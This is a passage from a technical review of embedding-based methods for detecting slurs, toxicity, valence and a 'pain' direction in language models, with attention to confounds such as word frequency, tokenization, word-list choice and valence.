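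Foster (2024) goes further in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, arguing that slurs and their counterparts overlap through shared stereotypes but do not mean the same thing. She compares slurs with "chick flick", a derogatory label that people apply to some films that are not romantic comedies and withhold from some that are. Her examples include the slurs for feminists, liberals, transgender people and Jews that Hoeken and colleagues use. If she is right, subtracting the neutral term from the slur does not completely cancel the group, and the difference includes stereotypes about some of its members. Averaging the differences removes stereotypes specific to one group but keeps any that the groups share.

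### Computing the scores

The team took the vectors from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers and 768 entries per vector. Models of this kind read the whole text at once, so a hidden state reflects the words on both sides. For each of the 30 terms, the researchers drew ten comments at random from 5.8 million posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2023. They averaged the hidden states of the term's pieces over all the layers:

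$$w_c = \frac{1}{kL}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{i} h_i^{(j)}$$

The inner sum runs over the $k$ pieces of the term in comment $c$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging $w_c$ over the ten comments gave one vector per term, and the fifteen differences between the paired terms' vectors gave the direction $v$.

To score a new word, the researchers computed the cosine between its vector and $v$. They classified a word with a positive score as hateful and one with a negative score as neutral. Zero is not always a natural threshold. The midpoint between the two averages has the dot product

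$$\frac{\mu_S + \mu_N}{2} \cdot (\mu_S - \mu_N) = \frac{\|\mu_S\|^2 - \|\mu_N\|^2}{2}$$

with the direction, which is zero only if the two averages have the same length. If they don't, a threshold of zero favours one class. This affects accuracy but not the correlation between scores and human judgments.

### Slurs and other words for people

The first test used 40 slurs and 30 neutral terms from the pairs the team had not used to build the direction. Accuracy was 0.90. The published precision and recall imply that the method classified all 30 neutral terms correctly and missed seven slurs. This result is the best evidence that the direction distinguishes slurs from group names, because the neutral terms are names of groups, such as "Albanians" and "Protestants". The word "people" cannot explain the whole result, since it occurs in only nine of the neutral terms. Register could explain more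 of it, because the neutral terms are again formal.

A harder test used HateXplain, a collection of more than 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Annotators had marked the words in each post that led them to consider it hateful or offensive. Hoeken and colleagues selected 100 nouns for people and scored each occurrence in the context of its post. Accuracy was 0.77, while labeling every use hateful would give roughly 0.56, based on the published figures. The team then averaged the scores and the annotators' marks for each noun, and the two averages correlated at $r = 0.79$.

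These nouns include general insults such as "idiot" and "coward" as well as slurs, so the direction may track insults to people more broadly. The list also shares one word, an insult for prostitutes, with the fifteen slurs used to build the direction, so the test is not fully independent.

The team then varied the pairs. In one version they replaced every neutral term with "person" or "people", which should remove the control for topic. In another they kept only the six pairs about ethnicity and nationality. The last two columns of the table give the shares of hateful and neutral uses in HateXplain that the method classified correctly.

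| Slurs | Counterparts | Accuracy, Hatebase | Accuracy, HateXplain people | Correlation | Hateful uses correct | Neutral uses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Same group | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.790 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| All 15 | "Person" or "people" | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.755 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 6 | Same group | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.770 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 6 | "Person" or "people" | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.737 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

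Accuracy hardly changed, but the kinds of error did. With six matched pairs, the method found 95% of hateful uses but wrongly flagged almost half of the neutral ones. The correlations changed much less, which suggests the words kept roughly the same order while their scores shifted relative to zero.

The results for "person" fit poorly with the theory behind the pairs. Hoeken and colleagues stress careful pair selection, and the hateful terms did score lower with the vaguer counterparts. But if each neutral term had to name the same group as its slur, the vaguer counterparts should have caused the method to misclassify ordinary group names as slurs. In the Hatebase test, that happened to only one of the 30 neutral terms. The HateXplain list of people is a poor check on this point because its neutral words are mostly occupations, roles and relatives, such as "doctors" and "brother", and include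 no everyday names of ethnic groups.

### Whether slurs mean the same in every context

Hoeken and colleagues also tried one comment per term instead of ten, and accuracy on the nouns for people was 0.76. When they took the comments from The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters that Reddit later banned, accuracy stayed at 0.77 and the correlation at 0.79. They conclude that this confirms the linguistic theory that slurs keep their meaning across contexts.

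The experiment shows only that the direction is stable. The team changed only the comments used to build it, and each version averages over fifteen slurs and fifteen neutral terms. Even with one comment per term, an unusual use of one slur contributes a fifteenth of the slur average, so the meaning of individual slurs could vary a good deal without moving the direction much. The choice of terms also favours the conclusion, since the team kept only those they judged hateful in any use.

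A word's hidden state may also stay similar across contexts simply because the word is the same. In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) replaced occupation names in Wikipedia sentences with "person". BERT's vectors for "person" then had similar associations whichever occupation the sentence described, and the researchers needed extra steps to bring out the differences. They used only BERT's last four layers, which tend to reflect context more, whereas Hoeken and colleagues averaged over all layers, which gives more weight to the identity of the word. Repeating the comparison with words whose meaning clearly depends on context would show whether the method can detect a change in meaning at all.

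Neither source of comments separates out uses of a slur by members of the group it targets, who sometimes reclaim it. Hoeken and colleagues identify the non-derogatory use of the n-word within such groups as a question for future work.

The same researchers later found evidence that hatefulness does vary with context for a wider set of insults. For *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024) gathered about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary for offensive or derogatory words for people. Three raters judged how hateful the word's meaning was in each sentence, not the sentence as a whole. Of 1,888 word senses, the majority of raters found 319 hateful in some sentences and not in others. For example, all three found an insult for country people harmless when speakers used it about themselves and strongly hateful when they aimed it at someone else. The count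 probably understates the variation, because there were only about two sentences per sense.

Hidden states captured little of this variation. A classifier trained on the vectors of words in context reached an accuracy of 0.82 on senses with consistent ratings, but only 0.55 on senses whose ratings varied. This shows that stable vectors are weak evidence of stable meaning, but it does not refute the theory for slurs in the strict sense, because the words tested are a broader group than the fifteen slurs.

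### Nouns of all kinds

For their last test, Hoeken and colleagues sampled 100 nouns from HateXplain without restricting the sample to words for people. The list includes "lottery" and "stupidity" as well as many slurs, two of which also appear in the fifteen pairs. The correlation fell to 0.48 and accuracy to 0.55. The table shows how the method classified the 7,378 uses.

| Label from HateXplain | Classified as hateful | Classified as neutral |
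|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,487 | 1,337 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 2,562 |

Labeling every use neutral would have been right 62% of the time. The method classified 53% of the hateful uses as hateful, but also 44% of the neutral ones. The team reports that the accuracy is statistically significant, but with thousands of uses even a weak association can be significant. The correlation suggests that the scores rank the nouns moderately well, so a threshold other than zero might have given better accuracy. However, the correlation and the accuracy are not directly comparable, because the correlation counts each noun once and the accuracy counts each use.

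Hoeken and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the test labels. HateXplain's annotators marked words that contributed to a post's hatefulness, not only words that are hateful in themselves. The largest group of missed words consists of terms such as "feminist", "homosexuals" and "refugee", which name the targets of hateful posts without insulting them. The objection is fair, because "feminists" is one of the fifteen neutral terms used to build the direction, yet the test counted "feminist" as an error when it scored as neutral.

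Even if this objection is right, the result is still poor, because most of the errors are words labelled neutral that scored as hateful. If all 1,337 missed uses were neutral, accuracy would rise to 73%, but labelling every use neutral would then be 80% accurate. Label problems could also explain some of the 1,992 false alarms, since the team counted every word in a harmless post as neutral, including any slurs. But the examples they give are ordinary words such as "pay", "tweets" and "propaganda". They blame part of the problem on a faulty noun filter, which let through words such as "lmao", but the filter doesn't explain why those words scored as hateful.

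A more likely reason is that all 30 terms behind the direction name people. The subtraction isolates what distinguishes an insulting name for a group from a neutral one, and nothing in the procedure determines where a word like "lottery" should fall. If so, the direction represents insults aimed at people, and a word for a dangerous object or a crime could score as neutral even when the method works as designed. The method did succeed on some words outside this range, flagging a word that Holocaust deniers use for the Holocaust and recognizing "fruit" in posts that used it as an insult for gay people.

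An earlier experiment in German had more success with words that do not name people. In *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces* (2021), Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues paired 100 insulting nouns for people with neutral words such as "man", "woman" and "human". They computed principal components from static word vectors, kept 15 to 111 components, and trained a classifier on the projections. With 90 pairs, the best F1 scores were 0.96 on new nouns for people, 0.90 on other nouns, and 1.00 on verbs and adjectives.

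Hahn and colleagues had an easier task, because they tested for profanity and each of their test lists contained only 25 profane and 25 neutral words. They also used more pairs, and a trained classifier instead of a single direction with a threshold of zero. Still, their result shows that pairs of words for people can yield a distinction that applies to other words. It also fits the register explanation, since a vulgar verb has the same register as a vulgar noun even when it insults nobody.

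## How word frequency and the choice of words change the result

Most of the slurs that Hoeken and colleagues collected were too rare to use. Frequency also affects the words that remain, because a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs in the training text as well as on its meaning. Two lists whose words differ in frequency can separate for that reason alone. Researchers have tested the size of this effect by changing word frequencies or the words themselves and measuring the separation again.

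### The Word Embedding Association Test

The standard way to compare lists of words is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. It uses two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. To study a toxic lexicon, $X$ could hold harmful words, $Y$ neutral ones, $A$ unpleasant words and $B$ pleasant ones. The association of a word $w$ with the attributes is

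$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

and the effect size is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way, or in a large random sample of ways, and counts how often the difference between the groups exceeds the difference between the real lists.

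The 2016 draft *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* reports results for GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Insects were closer than flowers to unpleasant words (effect size 1.50), and weapons were closer than musical instruments to those words (effect size 1.53). The weapons test resembles a test of a toxic lexicon and has the same weakness. The unpleasant words include "murder", "kill" and "assault", so weapons could be close to them because they share a topic.

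The effect size reaches its maximum of 2 when every word in $X$ has one score, $p$, and every word in $Y$ has another, $q$. The standard deviation is then half the difference $p - q$, so the effect size is 2 whether that difference is 0.5 or 0.001. A large effect size therefore means that the gap is large compared with the variation among the words, but the gap itself can be tiny. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

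### Frequency in static word vectors

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors on the English Wikipedia. They grouped the words by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. With all three methods, the average was highest for pairs of frequent words. In GloVe, words of similar frequency also had fairly high cosines, even when both were rare, while words of very different frequency had low ones.

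Frequent words might really be closer in meaning, so the team shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained the vectors again. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes the information about meaning in its contexts. The cosines still depended on frequency, and words of different frequencies lay in different regions of the space. This held for all 78 combinations of training settings, and a measure based on ordinary distance gave the same result. A list of rare slurs and a list of common neutral words would therefore probably separate even in vectors that contain no information about meaning.

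In another experiment, Valentini and colleagues scored about 4,400 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he". They then made "he" rarer by deleting random sentences that contained it, until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000. After that, with GloVe, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Scores based on "african" and "european", or on "rich" and "poor", shifted similarly. These comparisons used only one word per side. Longer lists might average out some of the distortion, but not if most of the words on one side were rare, as may be true of a list of slurs.

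Nearest neighbours seem less sensitive to word frequency. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that the 1,000 nearest neighbours of the word at frequency rank $r$ have an average rank of about $1000 \cdot r^{0.17}$. By this formula, multiplying a word's rank by 1,000 multiplies its neighbours' average rank by only about three. Frequency may therefore have inflated the nearest-neighbour scores for the Hurtlex categories only modestly.

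Word frequency can also make a word-list score appear to measure something about society. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, computed WEAT scores from tweets in 214 US metropolitan areas. They tested whether names typical of Black Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans were, and compared the scores with five measures related to prejudice. The table gives the standardized coefficients. Every coefficient in the first two columns is statistically significant, and none in the last column is.

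| Measure | No controls | Social and economic controls | Control for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. Word vectors group rare words together, and people use negative words less often than positive ones, so rare names end up closer to negative words. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare on Twitter, and the test gives a higher bias score. The evidence is weakest for segregation, since controlling for name frequency left that coefficient no smaller than the social and economic controls did. But the same effect would also place rare slurs in a toxic word list closer to unpleasant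 words, whatever the slurs mean.

### The opposite error in BERT

Cosine similarity between BERT embeddings underestimates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgments. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had judged whether the word had the same meaning in both. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but a cosine threshold classified only 25% as the same. In a second dataset, which also included pairs of different words, frequent words again had lower cosines than human similarity ratings would predict.

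To find out why, the team took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and computed the smallest sphere that enclosed the word's ten vectors. The radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62, so the vectors of frequent words tend to be more spread out. Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, but frequency still helped predict the radius when the researchers controlled for the number of meanings.

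Word frequency could make the same list of rare slurs look scattered in one model and compact in another, even if both represented harm equally well. Valentini and colleagues found that rare words were more scattered than frequent ones in word2vec vectors trained on shuffled text, while Zhou and colleagues found that rare words have relatively high cosine similarities in BERT. The two effects are not exact opposites, because the first study compared random pairs of different words and the second mostly compared uses of the same word.

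### Rare slurs and split words

How much this matters depends on how rare slurs are. *MuTox* (2024), which presents a dataset of toxic speech, tested the word lists from *No Language Left Behind* on its English data. Remarks containing a slur were usually toxic, but few toxic remarks contained one, as expected if slurs are rare. Many more of the toxic remarks contained a variant of either of two common swear words.

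Some slurs are common, however. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators marked 7,065 toxic words and phrases in a collection of texts, only 1,334 of them distinct. The five most frequent included "stupid", "idiot" and a slur for Black people. A toxic lexicon can thus combine a few very common words with many rare ones, so even its categories could separate partly by frequency. Both studies counted words in data collected to study toxicity, where word frequencies may differ from those in a model's training text.

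Rare words are also more likely to be split into several tokens. No one appears to have counted how often tokenizers split the words in a toxic lexicon, but Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, measured how splitting affects cosine similarity between ordinary nouns and verbs. They compared pairs in which BERT's tokenizer splits both words, one word or neither, and gave all three groups the same distribution of similarity in meaning, as estimated from a dictionary database. Cosines were clearly highest when both words were split, and tended to be lowest when only one was.

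This pattern could produce a separation by itself. Suppose the tokenizer splits every word in a harmful list and none in the neutral list. Pairs of harmful words would have the highest cosines, pairs of neutral words somewhat lower ones, and mixed pairs the lowest. Tokenization would then make the harmful words look like a tight cluster away from the neutral words.

Splitting may not be the cause, though. Garí Soler and colleagues found the same pattern in CharacterBERT, a model that builds a single vector for each word from its letters, without splitting it. Word frequency is a likely alternative. Among nouns with a single meaning, words in pairs where both were split were about 160 times rarer on average than words in pairs where neither was. Either explanation would affect a list of rare slurs.

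Splitting words seems to make their cosines less accurate. A repeat of the test used only words within a limited range of frequencies. For nouns with one meaning, BERT's cosines correlated with the dictionary-based similarities at 0.52 when both words were whole and 0.44 when both were split. For nouns with several meanings, splitting did not clearly reduce accuracy.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked better overall than using only the longest piece. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applied WEAT in many languages, likewise found that averaging over pieces and over all layers gave the most sensitive test. A more sensitive test may also detect more of the frequency effect.

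### Current models

Recent studies disagree about how token frequency relates to embedding length in current models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, and found almost no relation between length and frequency.

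The effect of word frequency also depends on how long the model has trained and which embeddings are measured. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo early in its training. The input embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values, and their lengths were all similar. In the separate table of output embeddings, which the model uses to choose its next token, vector length increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. A version of OLMo that used one table for both input and output showed the same pattern.

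These differences in length don't affect cosine, but they do affect the difference of means. If rare tokens have longer vectors, rare slurs have more influence on the harmful average and more extreme projections. Scaling every vector to the same length before averaging removes this problem, but frequency may still affect where the vectors point, as Valentini and colleagues found in static vectors.

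What counts as a high cosine is also different in current models. *LLaCO* (2026) compared the input embeddings of 4,096 random tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of eight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The average cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, so most tokens are nearly at right angles to each other. An average of 0.06 within a list of slurs would be at least twice the average for the vocabulary, even though it looks negligible. A fairer baseline would be the average for other English words of the same frequency, since the vocabulary also contains word pieces.

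### How researchers choose their lists

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Some papers did not explain their choices, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

A word list's problems remain when a new study reuses it. The unpleasant words in WEAT come from a 1998 psychology experiment and include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". Writers may mention these more often in connection with some social groups than others, so a slur for one of those groups could be close to "jail" or "poverty" because of what people write about the group.

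The choice of list can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. The difference between the genres ranged from almost none to large depending on the list, so a researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could get a different answer by using a different list.

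Perfect separation is also easy to obtain. Antoniak and Mimno built each list from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. They subtracted the mean vector of one list from that of another, ranked the whole vocabulary along the resulting direction and measured how far apart the two lists were in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on New York Times articles, "murder", "rape", "manslaughter", "felony" and "assault" scored 1.000, after rounding, against a list that included "similarities" and "parallels". But a list of units such as "mile" and "yard" also scored 1.000 against a list that included "example" and "explanation". Perfect separation between a list of harmful words and a neutral list may therefore show only that the lists have different topics.

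The number of words also matters. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot's face to follow the emotions in a language model's replies. In six models, they built directions for valence, arousal (how exciting a word is) and dominance (how much control it suggests) from pole words, which have extreme ratings in a lexicon. Each direction was the difference between the mean vectors of the two poles, using the vectors with which the model chooses its next token. They then tested how well the projections of 300 other words onto these directions matched human ratings.

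The results were unstable with about 10 words per pole. They improved as the team added words and levelled off at around 50, where the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for valence and from 0.57 to 0.71 for dominance.

The levelling off is what averaging would produce, as with the fifteen slur pairs. Suppose that the part specific to each word is unrelated to the other words and to the shared difference $h$, and is three times as long as $h$. With $N$ words per list, the cosine between the measured direction and $h$ is about

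$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 18/N}}$$

This gives 0.60 for 10 words, 0.86 for 50 and 0.90 for 80. The fifteen slur pairs would give 0.67. These values depend on the assumed length, and Liu and colleagues studied single-token emotion words, so 50 is not a general minimum for toxic lexicons. Longer lists also cannot remove a frequency difference that runs through all the words, because that difference is part of $h$.

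### Remedies and their limits

Valentini and colleagues suggest giving both lists similar average frequencies. They warn that this is difficult with many words, and lists with equal averages can still differ if one mixes very common words with very rare ones. Garí Soler and colleagues used a limited frequency range, but differences remained. Among nouns with one meaning, words in pairs where both were split were still about four times rarer than words in pairs where neither was.

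Matching words by frequency can also introduce new differences. Neutral words as rare as the rarest slurs are likely to include many technical terms, such as "myxomatosis", a rabbit disease that Garí Soler and colleagues give as an example of a very rare word. These terms differ from slurs in register and topic as well as harm. Neutral words that share the slurs' topic avoid this problem, but they tend to be more common. Whether the lists are matched on frequency or topic, the slurs remain less pleasant than the neutral words. Closely matched lists also give a weaker signal. In Antoniak and Mimno's random lists, the more similar two lists were, the less of the variation between their words a single direction captured ($r = -0.67$).

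People who train their own vectors can instead duplicate documents in the training text until the words on both lists are equally frequent, or use a score that doesn't need vectors. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect of frequency in a score based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. But this score is a measure of the text, so it can't be used to see how a language model represents the words. Correcting the cosines afterwards is harder. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a regression predicting human similarity ratings from BERT's cosines, the explained variance rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

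A permutation test guards against chance, but not against confounds. If the harmful words are rare and the neutral ones common, random regrouping mixes rare and common words, and the real lists will stand out because of their frequencies. Swapping words only with others of similar frequency would fix this if the lists overlap enough in frequency. Very short lists are also a problem. Six words can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme division has a one-in-20 chance of arising at random. A nonsignificant result does not show that the lists are alike. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can support the claim that an association exists but cannot prove that there is none.

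Antoniak and Mimno add that a permutation test does not account for words the researcher could have chosen but did not. To see how much the result depends on the particular words, a researcher can draw many random lists from a larger lexicon and repeat the measurement on each. All these lists still share the lexicon's faults, so a second lexicon from an independent source is a stronger check.

Liu and colleagues tested a direction on held-out words, which shows whether it applies beyond the words used to build it. But if the held-out slurs are also rare and the held-out neutral words common, a direction that represents frequency will pass. A better test set would include common harmful words, such as "kill" and "stupid", and rare harmless words, because a direction that represents frequency would misclassify both groups.

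## Harm or mere unpleasantness

The words in a toxic lexicon are less pleasant than those in a neutral list, even when the lists are matched on frequency and topic. If a model strongly represents valence, or how pleasant a word is, this difference could separate the lists even if the model had no concept of harm. People have rated the valence of tens of thousands of words, so researchers can measure how closely a model's representations match those ratings and estimate how far apart valence alone would place the lists.

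### How strongly models represent valence

The NRC-VAD lexicon contains crowdsourced ratings of words for valence, arousal and dominance. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the lexicon's ratings of 44,728 English words with hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B. To find directions for valence and arousal, they used a collection of short texts labelled by emotion. They computed a vector for each of 27 emotions by subtracting the mean hidden state of neutral texts from the mean for texts expressing that emotion. They also asked the model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal. Then they computed the principal components of the 27 vectors and used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to find the combination of components that best predicted each set of ratings.

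The two directions fitted the 27 emotions closely, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a regression on so few points can fit well without generalizing. The rated words are a better test. At the best layers, projections of single words correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word does not convey.

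A correlation of 0.71 is enough to produce a wide gap between lists. Suppose that the toxic words' ratings average $\Delta$ standard deviations below those of the neutral words, and that the ratings within each list have a standard deviation of $s$. If projections follow the ratings with correlation $r$ plus normally distributed noise, the separation is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{r\Delta}{\sqrt{2(r^2s^2 + 1 - r^2)}}\right)$$

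where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.71 gives an AUC of 0.90. The same difference in arousal, with a correlation of 0.23, gives only 0.63. Valence is therefore much the more serious confound of the two.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, derived a valence direction from nine short stories, eight about different emotions and one neutral. They had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged Qwen3-4B's hidden states over the 50 versions, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. The direction separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.83. It also correlated at 0.70 with another set of human valence ratings for words, while an arousal direction built the same way reached at most 0.18 with arousal ratings.

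Random directions scored about 0.51 on the film reviews. When the team replaced the content words of the stories with invented words and kept the grammar, the score fell to 0.52, so sentence structure does not explain the result. However, this control cannot show whether the score depends on a text's meaning or its vocabulary, because replacing the content words removes both. The score of a direction built from averaged static word vectors would probably fall in the same way.

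Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured how much of the valence signal comes from vocabulary. He used 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from Gemma 2 27B's hidden states. Two-thirds of the way through the model, the first principal component correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings for the 45 emotions that had them. Averages of the stories' input embeddings, which ignore word order and context, gave a correlation of 0.48. The correlation stayed near 0.48 through the first 22 layers, then rose. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the input embeddings to 0.67, so the layers contribute far more to arousal than to valence.

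A direction is easy to mislabel. Radwan and colleagues built directions for 20 concepts, including fear, sarcasm and politeness, and tested each on stories about the others. The average AUC was 0.97 on a direction's own concept and 0.83 on the other concepts. The 0.83 is somewhat inflated, because the team chose whichever end of each direction gave the better score. Even so, a direction built from harmful words could separate them well because it represents something related to harm, rather than harm itself.

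The same method did poorly on toxicity. A direction built from toxic stories reached an AUC of only 0.59 on real comments. Radwan and colleagues suggest that toxicity may need several directions, or that the stories were too mild because the model that wrote them had been trained to avoid toxic language. Because the stories may have been too mild, the result is weak evidence that toxicity differs from valence. Scoring the same comments along the valence direction would be a better test.

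Short word lists can also miss valence altogether. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) replaced the stories with the bare names of the nine categories, and the resulting direction scored at chance (0.50) on film reviews. Doing clearly better took at least 20 paragraphs per emotion. Like the unstable directions from ten pole words per side, this result suggests that a failed separation may reflect the list more than the model.

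### A direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for a direction for pain, since descriptions of pain are also unpleasant. Their 200 core sentences fall into ten categories. Five are kinds of pain (physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion), and five are controls, including fear and negative emotion.

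The team wrote the sentences in two versions. One uses a rigid template in which only one or two key words change, and the other uses natural language. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and took the hidden state at the colon. From the difference of means $v$, they removed the principal components $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that explain half of the variation among the controls:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i \cdot v)\,u_i$$

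The 25 models have 2 to 72 billion parameters and come from five families. The natural-language direction makes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless" more likely. It makes words such as "calm" and "relaxed" less likely, but also "fear" and "concern". A pure valence direction would not group "fear" with "calm". The grouping is partly a result of the design, because the team subtracted sentences about fear.

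The overlap between pain and negative emotion depends heavily on that subtraction. The table gives the average cosines between directions under three baselines.

| Sentences subtracted | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | The two pain directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls for pain, neutral sentences for the rest | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
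| All controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The first row describes the directions used in the main experiments. The controls subtracted to build them include negative emotion, so, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, the low overlap of 0.21 is not evidence that the models represent pain almost independently of negative emotion. With neutral sentences as controls, the overlap is 0.77. Removing the negative-emotion part from a vector with that cosine leaves about $\sqrt{1 - 0.77^2} = 0.64$ of its length. The pain direction therefore shares much with general unpleasantness but does not reduce to it. A direction built by contrasting toxic words with neutral words corresponds to the second row, where the overlap is greatest.

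### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

To test the direction on new material, the team wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. Eleven categories contain hostility or pressure aimed at the model, such as insults, rejection of its work and threats to shut it down. Five contain a user who is suffering, for example from grief or physical pain. The other five contain ordinary conversations, such as casual chat. The team took the hidden state just before the model replied, projected it onto the direction, and standardized the projections within each model.

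Hostile conversations that targeted the model averaged 0.43 on the two pain directions, compared with −0.35 for ordinary conversations and −0.60 for those about a suffering user. General unpleasantness cannot explain this order, because the conversations about a suffering user averaged slightly higher than the hostile ones on the negative-emotion direction (0.29 versus 0.23) and higher on the fear direction (0.38 versus 0.16).

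"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the direction. Messages in which users described physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, had the lowest average of all 21 categories, at −1.43. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction may mostly track worthlessness, failure and emotional hurt. The categories also differ in both who is harmed and the kind of harm, since the users suffer grief and illness while the model faces insults and rejection.

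### What averaged word vectors can do

The table compares the team's results for the language models with those for the four sets of averaged static word vectors. The pain scores in the last two rows are standardized against the first-person sentences.

| Measure | Language models | GloVe, 100 entries | GloVe, 300 entries | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, natural sentences | 0.91–1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
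| AUC, template sentences | 0.82–0.94 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Cosine between the two pain directions | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harm to model minus user suffering | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| First-person pain | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Third-person pain | −0.07 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Averaged static vectors already separate pain from the controls this well, so an AUC of 0.85 between toxic and neutral words would not be evidence that a language model had learned anything about harm beyond which words occur together.

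The models differ more clearly in how closely the two pain directions agree. The template and natural sentences share little wording, so a direction that depends on particular words should change between the two sets, and in the static vectors it mostly does. The contrast is larger than the cosines suggest, because unrelated directions tend to have higher cosines in shorter vectors. The typical size for random directions is 0.06 with 300 entries and 0.02 with 4,000.

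The fall in the models' scores for third-person pain is harder to interpret. Third-person pain still separated from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, so the controls must have scored lower still. Part of the fall may be common to all third-person sentences. Comparing it with the fall for controls would show how much is specific to pain.

### The same insults with a different target

A stronger test is to keep the words but change their target. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile conversations so that users insulted themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". For anger and insults, the average score on the pain directions fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The negative-emotion score fell only from 0.79 to 0.68, as one would expect if that direction mainly tracks unpleasant words. In 19 of the 60 conversations, the rewriting changed more than the target, but excluding these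 made little difference.

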